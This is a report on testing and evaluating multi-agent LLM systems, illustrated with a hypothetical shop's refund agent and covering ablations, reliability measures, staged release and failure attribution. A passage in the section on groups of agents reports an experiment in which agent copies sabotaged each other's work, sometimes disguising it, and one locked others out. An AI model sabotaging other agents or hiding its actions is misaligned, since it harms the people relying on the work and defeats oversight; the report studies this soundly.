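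Kim and Liu (2026) describe the 87% as covering "unseen tasks" in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, an article on Google's research site about an earlier version of the paper with 180 configurations. The paper's claim is narrower, since the held-out configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest. The formula had trouble predicting success rates on a benchmark that Kim and colleagues left out entirely, and it needs the single agent's success rate as an input. The kitchen shop would therefore have to build and test a single refund agent before using the formula to decide which kind of team to try. It could not use the formula to predict what share of refunds that team would get right.

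### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a theoretical argument. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write from *C* and pass on. Information theory's data processing inequality then says that

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. Anyone able to answer from the summary could also answer from the full text, by writing the same summary first.

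The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of all the information in its context. Real models overlook facts in long or cluttered inputs, so a good summary may be more useful to them than the original. Tran and Kiela accept this and predict that teams of agents will close the gap as the single agent uses its context less well. That prediction is consistent with Anthropic's advice to use sub-agents when one part of a job clutters the context for another.

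Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts, using four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. Each system had the same number of "thinking" tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of the questions correctly on average. Debating agents reached 38.0%, and a chain of agents that each handled one step reached 37.6%. With 100 tokens, the teams did better than the single agent, but Tran and Kiela set this result aside because no system could do any useful reasoning on so few.

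The title's claim has exceptions. On one of the two sets of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a budget of 500 tokens got 60.0% as a single agent and 66.0% in two of the teams. Tran and Kiela suspect that the way tokens are counted explains this, because the thinking Gemini displays in a single call stops well short of the requested budget, and a team makes several calls. Their count also leaves out prompts, so the messages that agents in a team read from each other don't count toward the budget.

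This result makes it hard to credit a team's higher score to teamwork when the team also had a bigger budget. But the difference between 39% and 38% is small, and the systems answered questions from knowledge, without tools or a changing environment. The result therefore doesn't show that a single agent would beat Anthropic's research system at finding hundreds of board members.

### How teams of agents fail

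To study how teams of agents fail, researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley, collected more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 modes. They call this scheme MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Human labellers agreed closely on how to apply it, and the researchers then built a language-model labeller to handle traces in bulk.

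The modes fall into three groups. *Specification and design* failures include disobeying the task's instructions, as when a refund agent pays before a required inspection. *Misalignment between agents* accounted for about a third of the failures and includes not asking for clarification, as when a policy sub-agent reads "delivered" and doesn't ask where the parcel is. *Verification* failures include checking the work incorrectly, as when an evaluator approves a refund the shop doesn't owe.

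Only the middle group of failures depends on having more than one agent, since a single agent can also ignore instructions or check its work badly. MAST describes how teams fail, but it doesn't compare them with a single agent given the same tasks and budget, so it can't show whether the teams were worth using. The models it studied, such as GPT-4o, are also old.

Later studies apply MAST to newer models. Its developers, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), worked with IBM to apply it to agents that handle faults in IT systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares how often some MAST failure modes appear in failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, and Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B also showed large gaps. Weak checking therefore remains a problem with newer models. Repeated steps, however, appeared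 in 71% of Gemini's failed runs and 59% of its successful ones, so some of what MAST labels as failure may be a normal part of exploring.

MAST also misses much of what goes wrong when companies build these systems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from the software site GitHub, including ones that arose while developers were connecting and maintaining components, and found that 63% were of types that MAST doesn't include. In a closer look at 50 of them, the share was 78%. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different parties and keep their information private. It found failure modes that MAST lacks, while three of MAST's modes, including the loss of conversation history, don't arise in that setting.

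### Memory, retrieval and planning

For components other than sub-agents, most of the evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers remove or disable one component and measure the change.

Adding memory can greatly improve performance on tasks that depend on it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which each session builds on earlier ones. Agents with an active memory completed over 80% of its tasks, compared with about 45% for agents with only a long context. How the system uses its memory also matters. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a separate memory agent decided at each step whether to remind the working agent of something. This scored 2.8 percentage points higher than showing the working agent the whole memory every time, which was still better than having no memory. The kitchen shop loads its notes whenever a customer returns, which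 is closer to the weaker design of always showing the whole memory.

The effect of adding a planner depends on the model. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which they could vary planning, tools and the handling of long histories while keeping the basic loop the same. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and one Mistral model in 176 settings. The planner was a written plan that the model could update and saw at every turn. It raised the success rates of weaker models, which otherwise tended to stop before trying to edit any code, but it also raised their costs. It hardly changed the success rates of stronger models but lowered their costs, mainly because they did less unnecessary checking after an edit. Measuring only success rates would have missed this saving.

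Fan and colleagues also tested a component that let the model retrieve old tool results after the harness had removed them to save space. Models rarely used it, and it did not improve accuracy.

*M-Plan* (2026) reports that success on formal planning problems fell substantially when the system could no longer retrieve cases from its own past experience, stored in long-term memory. When retrieving documents, the shop hardly needs an ablation to know that an agent without the current returns policy can't apply it, but it might need one to find out whether fetching five passages is better than fetching two.

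Removing a component sometimes improves the whole system. *MADE* (2026) presents a set of tests for agents that search for new materials. It reports that its agent did better without a tool that scored candidate materials, possibly because the scores were misleading.

*Agents that Matter* (2026), a different work from Kapoor's 2024 paper, provides the clearest evidence in favour of keeping components. Removing an agent from a team lowered success in 91% of the cases tested. Orchestrators mattered most in the teams that had them, and removing the agent that wrote the code cut the success rate of some coding teams by more than 60 percentage points. But a team that has divided its work into roles will naturally perform worse when it loses one, so these results don't show whether a single agent could have done the whole job.

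### Why removing one component at a time misleads

Two invented cases show a more general weakness of ablations. In the first, the kitchen shop has two evaluators that catch exactly the same errors. In the second, one component writes notes about customers and another reads them.

| Components | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical evaluators | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
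| Note writer and note reader | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

The two evaluators together add 10 percentage points to the success rate, and so do the two halves of the note system. If an engineer removes either evaluator from the full system, nothing changes, so both look useless, but removing both would lose all 10 points. If the engineer removes either half of the note system, success falls by 10 points, so the two halves appear to be worth 20 points together, twice their real value. If the engineer instead adds each half alone to the bare system, success doesn't change, so both halves look useless.

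Researchers have found both problems in practice. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers teams in which every agent has a clone. Removing one agent doesn't show what it contributes, because its clone can do the same work. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) tested the parts of an agent's skills by removing them one at a time. The values of the parts often added up to several times the skill's real benefit, or came out negative even though the skill helped.

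An ablation therefore measures a component's value only in the system it was removed from, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. This applies to both the shop's tests and Rajasekaran's step-by-step pruning of Anthropic's coding harness. The same work warns against changing two things together, which was the problem with Rajasekaran's first attempt. Another example would be replacing several agents with one while also allowing fewer model calls.

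### Testing combinations

A factorial test avoids these mistakes by trying the components in combination. The smallest version compares four systems, which have neither of two components, only the first, only the second, or both. *RPMS* (2026) used this design to test an agent on simulated household tasks with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The full system, with rules and memory, raised success from 35.8% to 59.7%, a gain of 23.9 percentage points. Rules alone added 14.9 points, and adding memory to the version with rules added the other 9. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the total gain was about half as large, at 11.9 points, which is consistent with better models needing less help.

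Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The abstract also lists retrieval, but Liu did not test it. On questions that combine facts from several articles, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten runs. On school mathematics, the best combination had three components and answered 43% of questions correctly, compared with 24% for all five. Using all five components lowered scores less with a 70-billion-parameter model and hardly at all with Claude Haiku 4.5.

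In Liu's ten-run averages, the value of reflection, an instruction to the model to assess its progress, depends on how an engineer tests it. Adding reflection to the version with tools lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193. Removing it from the version with tools, structured reasoning and reflection also lowered the score, from 0.220 to 0.215, but that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. A careful engineer would therefore conclude from the first test that reflection does harm and from the second that it makes no difference.

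Overall, though, Liu found less interaction than this example suggests. A formula that added up a separate effect for each component predicted the scores better than one that also included an effect for each pair, which counts against the view that interactions are the main danger. But the comparison is not decisive, because whether the system had tools accounts for about 86% of the variation in the 32 scores, and that leaves little variation from which to learn how the other four components combine. Tools mattered this much partly because the tool instructions also told the model how to submit an answer.

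Liu also argues that adding components one by one is unreliable because every addition to tools lowered the score on the mathematics problems, but the published scores contradict this. Tools alone scored 22%, tools with reflection 33%, and those two with structured reasoning 43%, so an engineer who added the most helpful component each time would have reached the best combination. Some of Liu's striking reversals come from single runs, and one combination that scored 0.254 in a single run averaged 0.170 over ten. The components other than tools were only paragraphs in a prompt, and the model had at most four steps per question, so a memory that persists for weeks might behave quite differently.

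The drawback of a factorial test is that each new component doubles the number of combinations to run. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) could test all eight combinations of three tools for an agent that translates mathematics into the proof language Lean. The refund agent has seven removable components and so 128 combinations, some of them meaningless, such as an orchestrator with no sub-agents to direct.

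Engineers can estimate each component's average effect by testing a well-chosen fraction of the possible combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested 8 of the 16 combinations of four components, selected so that interactions between pairs would not distort these estimates. A similar design for seven components needs only 16 of the 128 combinations. However, such small tests mix the effects of different pairs together, so an engineer may learn that some pair interacts without learning which.

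*Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a more informative test of a coding agent. The test would use 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five components: a permission gate, sub-agents, a planning mode, a to-do list and a compaction method. That is enough to estimate the effect of each pair separately if interactions among three or more components are negligible. The paper also proposes that researchers agree on one reference harness, so that independent teams can repeat each other's comparisons and pool the results. There are still no results from such a test on current frontier models, with long tasks, working memory and retrieval, and the same total cost for every combination.

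## Can tests predict how the assembled system will behave?

A factorial test can show which components help on average, but the kitchen shop also needs to know what its refund agent will do next month, after some components have changed. Suppose each of the eight kinds of component has three versions, such as last year's model, the current one and a new one. The shop could then assemble 3⁸ = 6,561 systems, and testing each on 200 conversations would take about 1.3 million conversations.

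This count leaves out stored memory. Notes recording only ten yes-or-no facts about a customer could be in 1,024 states, which would raise the number of combinations to about 6.7 million. Real notes are free text, so nobody can list all their possible states.

The shop runs only one of these systems at a time, though, and can test that one before releasing it. Engineers can also test every pair of versions together using just fifteen well-chosen configurations. Ongoing changes to the system are a harder problem. There are 16 ways to replace a single component with another version, each producing a different configuration, and suppliers can make some of those replacements without asking the shop.

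### From components to whole tasks

Engineers can test an agentic system at several levels, from a single component to the system in daily use.

| Level | What the shop's engineers do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Check that the refund tool rejects an amount above the purchase price | Trouble that arises only when components work together, as with the unseen mixer |
| Whole task | Send a customer's message to the full system and check the result | Situations outside the test set, and luck, since one success may not repeat |
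| Repeated runs | Send the same message many times | Situations outside the test set, and later changes to the system |
| Staged release | Give a new version to a small share of customers first | Rare faults, and faults that take weeks to develop |
| Monitoring in use | Watch refunds, complaints and traces | Failures that look like successes |

Success rates for separate steps are a poor guide to success on long tasks. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested whether multiplying these rates together predicts how often agents complete a whole task. They ran 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked jobs in simulated business software. On the 20-job chains, the success rate was 33 percentage points higher than multiplication predicted. One reason may be that agents could often skip some jobs, since the median successful run took only 14 calls. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026)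 reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a mistake. Multiplying the success rates of early steps would therefore have overestimated success on those runs.

A whole-task test avoids this calculation, but it needs a sound way to check the result. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 507 business tasks, including retail refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. A simulated customer reveals some facts only if the agent asks for them. Software then compares the company's database with the required result, and the agent fails if it changed the wrong record, left out a change or made an extra one. Many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the database, so an engineer who checked only the tool calls and the final reply could easily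 have counted them as successes.

Checking only the database can mislead too. In Wan and colleagues' benchmark, excluding the chains that no model passed, the agent left the system in the correct final state in 77% of the failed runs on 20-job chains and failed only when it had to deliver the answer.

Test conditions are often cleaner than real ones. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares clean tasks with versions of the same tasks with added hazards. The five models that did best on the clean tasks passed 92.9% of them, but only 46.3% of the hazardous versions. Of the 13 models that tried each task four times, 12 passed fewer hazardous tasks, even counting their best of four attempts, than they passed clean tasks in one attempt. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on the clean tasks but first on the hazardous ones, so a company that relied on clean tests might not have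 chosen the model that handled hazards best.

### Repeated runs

Suppose an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use this example to explain why average success isn't enough. To measure consistency, they take the success rate *p* on each task over repeated runs, calculate

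(2*p* − 1)²

and average the results over all tasks. The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If approval was correct in the airline's case, *p* is 0.6 and the score is only 0.04.

Two agents with 60% accuracy can score very differently on this measure. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. The shop could give the first agent only the kinds of cases it gets right and send the rest to staff, but dividing up the cases would not help with the second.

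Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and airline customer service. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the requests, simulated tool failures and changed data formats. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when requests were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of doing a task.

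Their overall score also rewards agents for taking similar steps and using similar resources each time. The project's dashboard gives GPT-5.5 a consistency of 0.61 on one set of tasks and 0.84 on the other. A customer wouldn't notice some of the variation that lowers those figures, such as an agent taking unusual steps to reach the right refund. The airline set had only 26 tasks because nearly half of the original 50 contained errors.

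Li and colleagues measured only success, with 20 attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have passed almost none of them all 20 times, so its successes were concentrated in tasks it could do reliably. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B passed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. A programmer who can check the result and try again might still find it useful, but the shop needs each refund to be right the first time.

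With newer models, which one is better can depend on whether the user can try more than once. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested models on difficult programming tasks, with five attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but Astra earned full credit in all five attempts on 15 tasks and Opus on 9.

Comparing single runs can also be unreliable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points, even though nothing had been changed between them. Much of this variation remained when they set the models' "temperature", which controls randomness in word choice, to zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. An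 improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

A company that cares about one task may need even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. When they compared three runs of one pairing with three of another, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. When they scored the finished programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement remained, which more runs on the original year's flights would not have revealed.

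### The setup behind a score

Test results also depend on the computers that run the tests. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model, in one harness, on the same command-line tasks under six resource settings, from a strict limit to none. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Modest extra resources mainly prevented crashes. With more than about three times the recommended amount, agents could also use heavier methods, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match. Terminal-Bench, the benchmark it used, has since set its resource limits by the same method.

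The tasks themselves can be faulty. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of that benchmark's 89 tasks. Correcting them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents. Tests like these seem better at ranking systems than at predicting how often a system will succeed. The formula from Kim and colleagues' scaling study had the same weakness.

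Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested the effect of replacing the whole harness. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same system. Most differences in overall success were small.

There were a few exceptions. The harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others with one model, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had been cut off for length. With a different model, it beat a rival harness by 14 points. Engineers who tested OpenCode with only one of these models and expected similar results with the other would have been wrong. The shop therefore has good reason to repeat its tests whenever the model changes, though these results don't show that every change affects the whole system.

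Some effects appear only when a system nears a limit, such as a full context window. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed how a harness shortened old tool results and how it responded when work stalled. With a very small context window, the number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. The shop would learn little about a component like this from short test conversations that never fill the window.

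### Groups of agents

Testing one agent thoroughly is not enough to predict how several will behave together. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents held decisive facts that favoured the better one. A lone agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time. In 400 trials per model, groups of most models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, worse than chance. Groups of Mythos 5, a more capable model, reached about 85%. The mixer refund was similar, since only the evidence sub-agent had seen that the box was at a collection point.

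In another experiment, three copies of a model had incompatible instructions: each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. They did not know about each other at first. Agents of every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work, and some disguised the sabotage. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled.

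The 98% figure needs careful interpretation because in some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out before it reversed course and agreed to a truce. A tester who recorded only the outcome would have missed the lockout.

Agents can cause trouble together even when their instructions don't conflict. Copies of one model tend to act alike, and when Anthropic had several of them submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with rapid, repeated requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. A tester who saw a single agent repeat its requests would have little reason to worry.

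Groups can also find things that separate agents miss. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's finds were outside the core code to which the separate agents had been assigned, and within that code the two methods found flaws at a similar rate per token. They had only 12 flaws in common, so the results of one method would have been little help in predicting the other's.

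These settings were artificial, and the agents in the sabotage experiment had far more control over each other's work than the shop's sub-agents need. But even an orchestrator that calls each sub-agent like a tool can miss the decisive fact if a sub-agent's summary omits it.

### The Claude Code degradation of 2026

In March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The model's weights were not the cause, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also reports.

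| Change | Reason | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Long thinking made the program look frozen | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | To make resuming a session faster and cheaper | 26 March | 10 April |
| Word limits on the model's messages | The new model, Opus 4.7, wrote too much | 16 April | 20 April |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. In Anthropic's earlier tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results than high effort but was much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, and Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most kept the new default. The tests correctly predicted a loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind and later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

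Deleting old reasoning was a sound idea, but the implementation had a bug. Anthropic temporarily stores the text of a conversation so that the model does not have to process it again with each new message. After an hour without activity, the stored text has expired and the system has to process everything again. Engineers wanted to shorten the conversation at that point by removing the model's older reasoning once, but the software removed it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly lacked any record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up users' allowances faster, because the system kept having to reprocess text.

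The bug got past human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which few tests would include. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One involved message queuing and ran only for staff. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

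Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. It tested these limits for several weeks and saw no decline on the tests it had chosen. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the instructions one at a time. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits.

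The changes affected different users at different times, which made the decline look widespread but inconsistent. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. According to the dates Anthropic gave, two of the changes were active together from 26 March to 7 April, and none was active between 10 and 16 April.

Anthropic promised several remedies. More of its staff will use the exact version the public has. Every change to Claude Code's standing instructions will go through a broad set of tests on each model, and engineers will keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model. Changes that might reduce quality will go through a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual release. The company is also giving its automated code reviewer access to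 more of the surrounding code. When engineers tested the reviewer with this added context on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users, compares them with everyone else and widens the release if nothing looks wrong. These users create situations that no tester imagined, such as abandoning a conversation and resuming it an hour later. The company can also withdraw the new version before most users have received it.

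Testing a new version on a small share of conversations reveals only common faults. Suppose the shop has 20,000 conversations a month and gives the new version 1% of them. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in the first month. Gradual declines are even harder to detect. At this rate, the shop would need nearly a year and a half to collect the roughly 3,500 conversations needed to detect a three-point fall like the one from combining memory and retrieval. A larger share would give an answer sooner but expose more customers to any fault.

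False notes in the system's memory may take weeks to affect a refund, and by then the shop may have released the new version to everyone. Restoring the old software doesn't remove notes that the new version wrote, so engineers would also need to record which version wrote each note. A staged release covers only changes whose timing the shop controls. If the tracking vendor changes what "delivered" means, every customer gets the change at once.

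Monitoring continues after the release. The shop might track the average refund, the share of claims refused, the number of tool calls per conversation and the number of complaints. It should also compare refunds with an independent record, such as the warehouse's list of returned goods, because the agent's reply can look normal even after a failure.

Traces can reveal changes that average scores hide. In an independent audit described by InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing straight away. The symptoms closely matched the three causes Anthropic identified, though the company's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with the agent notices a fall in quality and can correct it, but in an automated process it may go unnoticed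 until several tasks later.

### Whether bounded uses are predictable enough

A company may not need to foresee everything its agent could do if it tests the whole system, releases new versions gradually, adopts better models as they appear and gives the agent only narrow tasks with limited possible damage. Much of the evidence supports this approach. Opus 5 passed nearly half of Li and colleagues' business tasks on every attempt, so a company could start with tasks like those. In the hidden-information experiment, groups using Mythos 5 did far better than those using earlier models. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation.

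Their paper also addresses the claim that capable enough models will be reliable. They accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. In the blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that reliability would stop being a separate concern in unsupervised, high-stakes work once accuracy reached 99.9 to 99.999%. They doubt that agents will become fully reliable in about three years, as a straight-line projection of recent progress implies, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

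Tests can establish a low failure rate only with many runs. If an agent succeeds in all of 20 attempts, its true failure rate could still be nearly 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The test cases must also resemble real ones, and the system must not change during testing or afterwards.

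The shop can accept a much higher failure rate if it limits the cost of each failure. Suppose its agent pays 1,000 refunds a month, none above $50, and 1% of them are wrong. The shop can lose at most $500 a month to wrong refunds, and it doesn't need to know which customers will receive them. But if an update makes every refund wrong, the shop could lose $50,000 a month even with the limit per refund. It therefore also needs a limit on total refunds per day. Neither limit protects customers whose valid claims the agent refuses, so they need an easy way to reach a person.

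Human review can also make less reliable agents acceptable, as it has for coding assistants, if the reviewer has enough information to notice a mistake. The employee who approved refunds for mixers without seeing them lacked that information.

The case for bounded use is therefore good where a company can limit its total losses, reverse mistakes and retest after each change, but weak where a single error does lasting harm or would go unnoticed. A public record from many companies would settle the matter if it showed the failure rates they predicted before each release and the rates they then measured in use, including after suppliers changed components.

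## Can a failure be traced to the component that caused it?

Even after thorough testing, the kitchen shop's refund agent will sometimes pay money the shop doesn't owe, and the engineers then have to decide what to change. Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step that caused a run to fail. A crashing program often reports the line where it stopped, but an agent that pays a wrong refund usually finishes normally and sends the customer a polite reply, so engineers have to look for the mistake in the trace.

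### Two definitions of the faulty step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an agent's mistake in a failed run a "decisive error" if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed. The steps before the mistake stay the same, while later steps can change in response to the correction. They blame the earliest decisive error if a run contains several.

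Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, attribute a failure to the earliest step after which it was inevitable. A mistake doesn't count if a later component has the job of catching it. So if one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later misses it, they blame the verifier.

The first definition identifies where the trouble began, and the second identifies where the system lost its last chance to recover. *DCFA* (2026) mentions one project that locates the mistakes that set off a cascade and another that lists every error in a run. MAST's failure types describe what went wrong without naming a step. Because the definitions differ, two studies can both report "step accuracy" but score it against different correct answers.

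### A wrong refund with three causes

Suppose the agent again relies on an outdated policy page, as it did with the espresso machine. A customer returns a discounted blender 20 days after delivery. The page allows 30 days for returning sale items, but the current limit is 14.

| Step | What the system does | What would have prevented the refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieval returns the old page | Returning the current page |
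| 2 | The planner writes a plan with no check that the policy is current | Including that check |
| 3 | The policy sub-agent finds that day 20 is within 30 days | Nothing, given what it received |
| 4 | The evaluator compares the refund with the old page and approves it | Noticing the date on the page |
| 5 | The refund tool pays $140 | Nothing, given the approval |

Correcting step 1, 2 or 4 alone would have stopped the payment, so all three are decisive errors. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a failed run can contain several such errors. Zhang and colleagues' rule selects retrieval because it came first. Chen and colleagues' rule selects the evaluator if the shop had told it to check dates. Neither rule selects the planner, but adding the missing check might be the best repair because it would also catch other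 outdated pages.

Each correction would in fact have prevented the refund, but calling one fault *the* cause is partly a convention. The engineers should choose based on what they want to do next. For example, deleting the old page is the quickest fix for tomorrow's customers.

Deciding when a failure became inevitable also takes some judgment. The orchestrator could conceivably have halted the payment even after the evaluator approved it, so if we count every conceivable continuation, the failure became inevitable only when the money left. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering which component was responsible for catching the error, but people decide how to assign that responsibility. If the shop never assigned date checks to the evaluator, the evaluator did its job as specified.

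The thought experiment can also find too few causes. Suppose the system's memory held a false note promising this customer a refund, and either the old page or the note alone would have been enough to get the payment approved. If engineers correct only one of them and let the rest of the run unfold as it would have, the payment still goes through. Neither the page nor the note is then decisive, even though correcting both would have saved the $140.

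The trace also starts too late to capture some relevant events. Retrieval returned a page that was in the folder, but the trace doesn't include the employee who left it there months earlier.

### What the first benchmark found

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for automatically tracing failures to their source. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled all but one of the systems. The exception was Magentic-One, a hand-built team with an orchestrator. Three experts read the logs and agreed on the responsible agent and step for each failure, which took them about 84 hours in total. They were unsure of 15 to 30% of their own first answers.

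The researchers then had a language model, mainly GPT-4o, do the same job in three ways. In the *all-at-once* method, it read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the *step-by-step* method, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the *binary search* method, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained.

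The all-at-once method was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, presumably because that requires an overview, but it found the right step only about 9% of the time. The step-by-step method was best at finding the step, with 14.2% accuracy, but named the right agent only 32% of the time. Averaged in the same way, random guessing would have found the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12% of the time, so even the best method was barely better than chance at finding the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell to nearly zero.

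The methods were more useful for analysing many failures together than for diagnosing a single one. When Zhang and colleagues counted the verdicts on Magentic-One, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. An engineer with a hundred wrong refunds might therefore learn which component to work on first, even if many of the individual verdicts were wrong.

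### Whether the experts' answers were right

Some of the poor scores reflect doubtful answers in the benchmark. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When failures and considered the official answer uncertain in 14. In 9 of those, the system had tried several plans in one session, each with its own fatal mistake. In 5, two agents shared the fault. For example, an orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In 7, the reviewers found no clear error at the step the experts had blamed.

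GPT-5 found the official step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that blaming a single step is "often ill-posed", because any of several repairs can fix the same run.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Yeonjun In, Sungchul Kim and colleagues had three experts mark 289 failure logs independently and kept their disagreements, which affected up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect the system to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code, so they would blame different steps. When the researchers sampled several answers from language models, these covered the experts' different views well. They conclude that the models were never bad at attributing failures and that earlier benchmarks had misjudged them.

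Bad answers in the benchmark explain only part of the low scores, and the models' own mistakes explain another part. A model that can give several answers, any of which may match one of several experts, has an easier task than a model that must give just one. GPT-5 also missed the right step in nearly half of the cases Ma and colleagues considered clear.

### Fuller traces and newer models

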